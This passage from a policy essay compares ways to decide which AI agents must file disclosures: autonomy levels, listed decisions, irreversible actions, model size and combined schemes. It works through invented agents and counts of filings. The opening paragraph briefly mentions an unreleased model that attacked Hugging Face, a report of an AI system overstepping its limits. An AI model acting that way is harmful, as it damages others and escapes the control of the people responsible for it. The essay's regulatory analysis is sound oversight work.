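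Others would tie duties to an agent's use, as the EU's high-risk list does, or to the company behind it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies rather than to individual models or uses. Such a rule could cover systems that a company uses only internally, including the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face, without anyone having to assign them an autonomy level.

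## Autonomy compared and combined with other triggers

Instead of setting a threshold at L4, a law could regulate large developers as companies. It could also base the disclosure duty on the type of decision an agent takes part in, on the agent's power to take irreversible or costly actions, or on a combination of triggers that includes autonomy. Each choice would cover different agents.

### Five triggers and four agents

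| Trigger | Form agent | Invoice agent | Status monitor | Credit assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 or above | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Part in a listed decision about people, such as a loan, job or benefit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Power to take irreversible or costly actions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Large model or developer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
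| L4 or above, and power to take such actions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The autonomy trigger covers the harmless status monitor and misses the credit assistant, whose errors can cost someone a loan.

A list of decisions corrects both results but omits the form agent, which helps the applicant and takes no part in the benefits office's decision. That omission is defensible if the law is meant to protect people from institutions that use agents, but looks wrong if the law is meant to prevent harm, because an error in the application can hurt the household.

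A trigger based on the power to act sensibly covers the invoice agent and exempts the monitor. But it misses the credit assistant, because its scores cause harm only through the officer who relies on them. Also requiring L4 would change nothing for these four agents, but it would exempt an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a clerk to send with one click. Hsu and colleagues consider such an assistant riskier than a fully autonomous read-only agent when they compare only the agents' actions. They add that sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier, so exempting the monitor would be harder to justify if its servers held patients' records.

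Lawmakers would have to define "irreversible". *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, weights actions from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion, with 0.9 for a committed payment and 0.8 for an email. Anthropic also gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. But *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) classifies an agent's emails as reversible when they forward documents to the responsible department, where a person can catch mistakes. Both views are reasonable for the emails they concern, so a law would do better to list specific actions than to rely on the word "irreversible".

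A size trigger can't distinguish the four agents if they run on the same model. Training-compute thresholds also ignore the computing power a model uses once it is running, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, and an agent may run for days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators rely on companies' own figures, which they can't independently check. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still values such thresholds as a simple, if imprecise, way to select models for closer attention. The thresholds can also cover unreleased models.

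*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, accepts computing thresholds at most as a first filter. It also suggests three practical considerations for choosing any threshold: when the deciding fact becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Applied to agents, they give these results:

| Trigger | When the fact is known | How to measure it | Who could verify it |
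|---|---|---|---|
| L4 or above | Available settings before sale, actual settings after deployment | Settings, tests or logs | An inspector with access to them |
| Listed decision | When the provider states a purpose or the deployer chooses a use | Compare the use with the list | People affected, if they know an agent took part |
| Irreversible or costly actions | When the deployer grants tools and permissions | Compare the permissions with a list of actions | An inspector with access to them |
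| Model size | Before training, as an estimate | Count the training operations | Companies that run the data centres |

The question about actions is the easiest for a deployer to answer, because the deployer can read its own permissions. The public can't verify any of these facts on its own, so each trigger needs inspections or some other outside check.

### A count with 1,000 agents

Suppose a country has 1,000 agents, of which 400 are at L4 or above, 100 could do serious harm, and 40 fall into both groups.

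| Trigger | Filings | Dangerous agents found | Dangerous agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 or above | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| Both L4 or above and serious harm | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Either L4 or above or serious harm | 460 | 100 | 0 |
| Serious harm alone | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In this example, autonomy doesn't help find dangerous agents. It covers 40% of all agents and 40% of the dangerous ones, so picking 400 agents at random would also find 40 dangerous ones on average. Requiring both conditions avoids 360 filings but still misses 60 dangerous agents. Requiring either condition finds all the dangerous agents, but 360 of the filings are about harmless ones. The last row is better than any of these, so an authority that could reliably recognise dangerous agents wouldn't need autonomy as a trigger.

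The overlap changes how useful autonomy is:

| Dangerous agents at L4 or above | Found by the autonomy trigger (400 filings) | Filings if both are required | Filings if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 490 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 460 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 410 |

The autonomy trigger does worse than random selection when the overlap is 10, but it is a reasonable filter when the overlap is 90, especially if nobody can test for harm directly.

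Real laws fall between these cases because they identify dangerous agents with imperfect lists of decisions and actions. Suppose a list covers 70 of the 100 dangerous agents and, by mistake, 50 harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to autonomy. If the law then adds every agent at L4 or above, an overlap of 40 means 352 extra filings to find 12 more dangerous agents, or about 29 filings for each. An overlap of 90 means 320 extra filings to find 27 more, or about 12 for each.

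To choose between requiring both conditions and accepting either, lawmakers would therefore need to know how much the conditions overlap, how many dangerous agents the list misses, and how much finding one is worth. In the original count, accepting either condition adds 420 filings and finds 60 more dangerous agents. If a filing costs 1,000 euros, finding each of those 60 agents costs 7,000 euros.

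Few groups of actions in Anthropic's data combined high risk with high autonomy, which suggests a small overlap between the two. But the data cover only single actions by one company's models, and Anthropic expects such combinations to become more common. A survey of a few hundred randomly chosen deployments would be more informative.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) offers a reason to choose a broad trigger even without this knowledge. It argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, even if size is a poor measure of risk, because the government learns much more than it would by doing nothing. That argument is stronger for a handful of large developers than for 460 agents, many of which may belong to small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that overly broad criteria for incident reports can make the important reports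 hard to find. A register in which 360 of 460 entries concern harmless agents could have the same problem.

### The grid of autonomy and agency

Several published schemes combine autonomy with other factors, although their purpose is to help organisations design or control agents. Safin and Balta, of the Bavarian research institute fortiss, place agents on a grid. One axis is the L1 to L5 scale, and the other has five levels of agency:

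| Agency level | What the agent can do | Invented agents at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about the text it receives | |
| 2 | Use safe local tools, with no access to external systems | |
| 3 | Read external sources without changing them | Status monitor, credit assistant |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft | |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions | Form agent, invoice agent |

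An action's agency level doesn't depend on who approves it. A submitted application is equally hard to withdraw whether or not the applicant approved it first. But if the form agent could only save a draft on the agency's website, its agency level would fall to 4.

Safin and Balta argue that the two axes constrain each other. An agent should be able to do fewer things when people are less available to correct its errors, so that it can do those things reliably alone. They consider a read-only agent with high autonomy workable even under strict compliance rules, and their example of one closely resembles the status monitor. An agent that makes costly changes without approval would be the most valuable but also the hardest to deploy.

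The grid has no weights or formula. Its curves connect combinations that should be equally workable, but they are only a sketch, and Safin and Balta leave testing them to future research. If used as a trigger, the grid would avoid the mistake with the status monitor. It would still make the mistake with the credit assistant, which has low autonomy and can only read, because neither axis measures what the assistant's score means to an applicant.

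One of their worked examples shows another difficulty. A public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first, the design allowed for an expert to approve every email. As the agent became more accurate, the designers dropped that step and required an expert only when the agent's confidence was low. They now rate it L5 for clear cases and L4 for doubtful ones. The improvement in accuracy would thus have triggered a filing duty that began at L5.

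### The TrustX risk classification

TrustX, the questionnaire by Liu and colleagues, scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. Besides autonomy, they cover:

- the agent's decisions and actions: decision scope, action authority, reversibility, and whether one action sets off others;
- its reach: the systems it can access, how many people a failure could affect, and its control over other agents;
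- its data: sensitivity, long-term memory, harm from combining data, and the routes by which data can leave.

The dimensions have equal weight in an average, but the average never changes an agent's risk tier. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and high-risk if any score is 3 or if it is at L5. Liu and colleagues want to prevent many low scores from hiding one serious danger.

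This makes the top tier easy to reach. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, and the scores were independent, it would have a 72% chance of at least one 3. Real scores are related, so the true figure would be lower. Still, four of the seven example agent types that Liu and colleagues score are in the top tier, and none is in the lowest.

The scores for decision support systems show how TrustX would treat the credit assistant. These systems are at L1 or L2 and their scores average only 1.42, but access to regulated data puts them in the top tier. The status monitor would also be in the top tier because it is at L5. TrustX therefore works like a rule that either condition can trigger, so it covers the credit assistant but also burdens the monitor. For both systems, the top tier's controls can include reporting to regulators.

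The invoice agent's tier is uncertain. The questionnaire gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, but the example scores give agents that make purchases and payments a 1 for action authority and a 1 for reversibility. This puts them in the medium tier, although their power to pay seems to put them in the top one. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as illustrative and admit that users may interpret the questions differently. They report no validation study, and two companies could easily file different tiers for the same product.

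### Other combined schemes

Some schemes handle the credit assistant better by rating advice according to who relies on it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) combines impact, autonomy and the severity of an agent's tools. It gives an impact of 5 out of 10 to recommendations for a person with power over consequential decisions, and 1 to retrieving information. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also rates autonomy separately from the consequences in an agent's field, and high autonomy can move a system into a stricter tier.

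For banks, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes an internal register that sorts agents by how many steps they take between human checks, how reversible their actions are, and how much a failure could affect. An agent that makes irreversible payments with little review would be in a different tier from one that drafts memos, even if both run on the same model.

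Singapore's central bank has come close to adopting such a combination. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, its proposed guidelines would have financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and the degree of human involvement. The central bank issued final guidelines in October 2026, which take effect a year later (Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026)). Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that it also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents. Outsiders don't see a bank's internal inventory, but having one would make a later filing much easier to prepare.

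### Letting consequences decide who files

A law could instead use possible consequences to determine who must disclose, and autonomy to determine what and how fast. Suppose the duty applied to any agent that takes part in a listed decision about people or can take a listed irreversible action. The invoice agent, the form agent and the credit assistant would be covered, and the status monitor would not. Their levels could then determine the rest:

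| Level | What the filing must explain | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | What the agent contributes and who decides | 15 days |
| L4 | Also which actions need approval, any spending limits, and evidence that people review what they approve | 5 days |
| L5 | Also who monitors the agent, how to stop it, and how long its logs are kept | 2 days |

The bank would submit a short entry for the credit assistant. If it later let a second agent grant loans on its own, it would have to explain how staff monitor and stop that agent. As with graded crash reporting, a company that understated its level would escape only part of the duty, and honest disagreements between raters would matter less for the same reason.

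It makes sense to require more logs as autonomy increases, because an L5 agent may have acted with nobody watching. An officer who requests every score from the credit assistant can say what happened, but the assistant still needs some logs because the bank may have to explain a score to an applicant.

The risk that an unsupervised agent will repeat an error hundreds of times is a weaker reason for faster reporting than it seems, because the deadline starts only once the company discovers the problem, and by then the company can stop the agent. A short deadline mainly protects other customers of the same product. For agents that only one company uses, 15 days might be enough at any level of autonomy.

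Reports also can't undo irreversible harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that where harm is both irreversible and larger than a bank can accept, the bank must block the action or send it through a separate process with its own authorisation, because detecting the harm afterwards is not enough. The description of the block may therefore be the most useful part of such a filing.

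This design still requires someone to maintain the lists, and people will use agents in ways that nobody listed. Someone must also determine autonomy levels, and mistakes there will still happen, though with less serious consequences.

### Drafting choices

A law could name the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which the grid and TrustX both borrow, so that companies could use one classification for several purposes. But versions of the scale already differ. In the original, an L5 agent's user can only read logs and shut it off, whereas Safin and Balta's L5 lets a supervisor intervene and review exceptions. The law would therefore have to include the definitions or replace the levels with questions such as "Can the agent pay without a person's agreement?" Such questions are easier to check, but they make different kinds of agents harder to compare and can become outdated. *The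 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends having a way to change both the metric and its threshold. An authority could make these changes quickly, but companies could then become subject to the law without a new vote in parliament.

The highest available autonomy setting is hard to understate, but it doesn't distinguish careful customers from careless ones. The default is what new customers get, but many may change it. Providers could therefore report both, and deployers could report the highest level they permit. A bank can't sensibly file separately for every agent its staff create, and BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform. For large platforms, Hsu and colleagues instead propose one profile for the whole platform that states the maximum autonomy it allows and includes proof that software enforces it. This saves a lot of work, but the profile doesn't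 show how well any particular agent performs, and one breach of the maximum invalidates the profiles of all agents that depend on it.

A company can classify its own agents cheaply but benefits from assigning them a low level. *Recursive Governance* requires the business owner to assign the impact score and the chief risk officer to countersign it. That is a useful check inside a bank, but both people work for the same employer. Independent assessors would be more credible, but also slower and more expensive. As a workable compromise, companies could classify their own agents and the authority could audit a random sample, including agents that companies consider exempt.

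Hsu and colleagues would ordinarily void a profile, and so require a new filing, when an agent enters a new field of use, gains a more consequential type of action or can delegate work in new ways. These events matter more than a new version number, but companies may disagree about whether an update could alter an agent's behaviour. Requiring a filing for every update would avoid this dispute, but 460 agents with monthly updates would produce 5,520 filings a year. Hsu and colleagues also mention automatic expiry unless the company renews its claim. Annual expiry would mean 460 filings a year, though an entry could be wrong for months. Also requiring a new filing after any of a short list of urgent changes would catch the most important ones sooner.

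Fixed costs are a good reason to exempt small firms from disclosure, since a filing that costs 1,000 euros is trivial for a bank but not for a shop with one employee. US labour law has similar exemptions. However, a credit broker with three employees could use an agent to score 20,000 applicants, who would need as much protection as a large bank's customers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the related point that some model developers have few employees but great influence. A shorter form for small firms would be safer than a full exemption, unless their agents affect few people and little money.

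Without penalties for misstatement, a company on the boundary between two levels has little reason to choose the higher one. If a false entry saves 5,000 euros and the authority detects 5% of false entries, the penalty must exceed 100,000 euros to make lying unprofitable. But a penalty that large would be unfair to a company that honestly interpreted a vague level differently from an inspector. The law could reserve heavy penalties for false factual claims, such as saying that payments require approval when they don't, and let companies correct a disputed level without a fine. Reducing penalties for prompt corrections would encourage companies to report their own mistakes, though some might file carelessly and wait to see whether anyone noticed.
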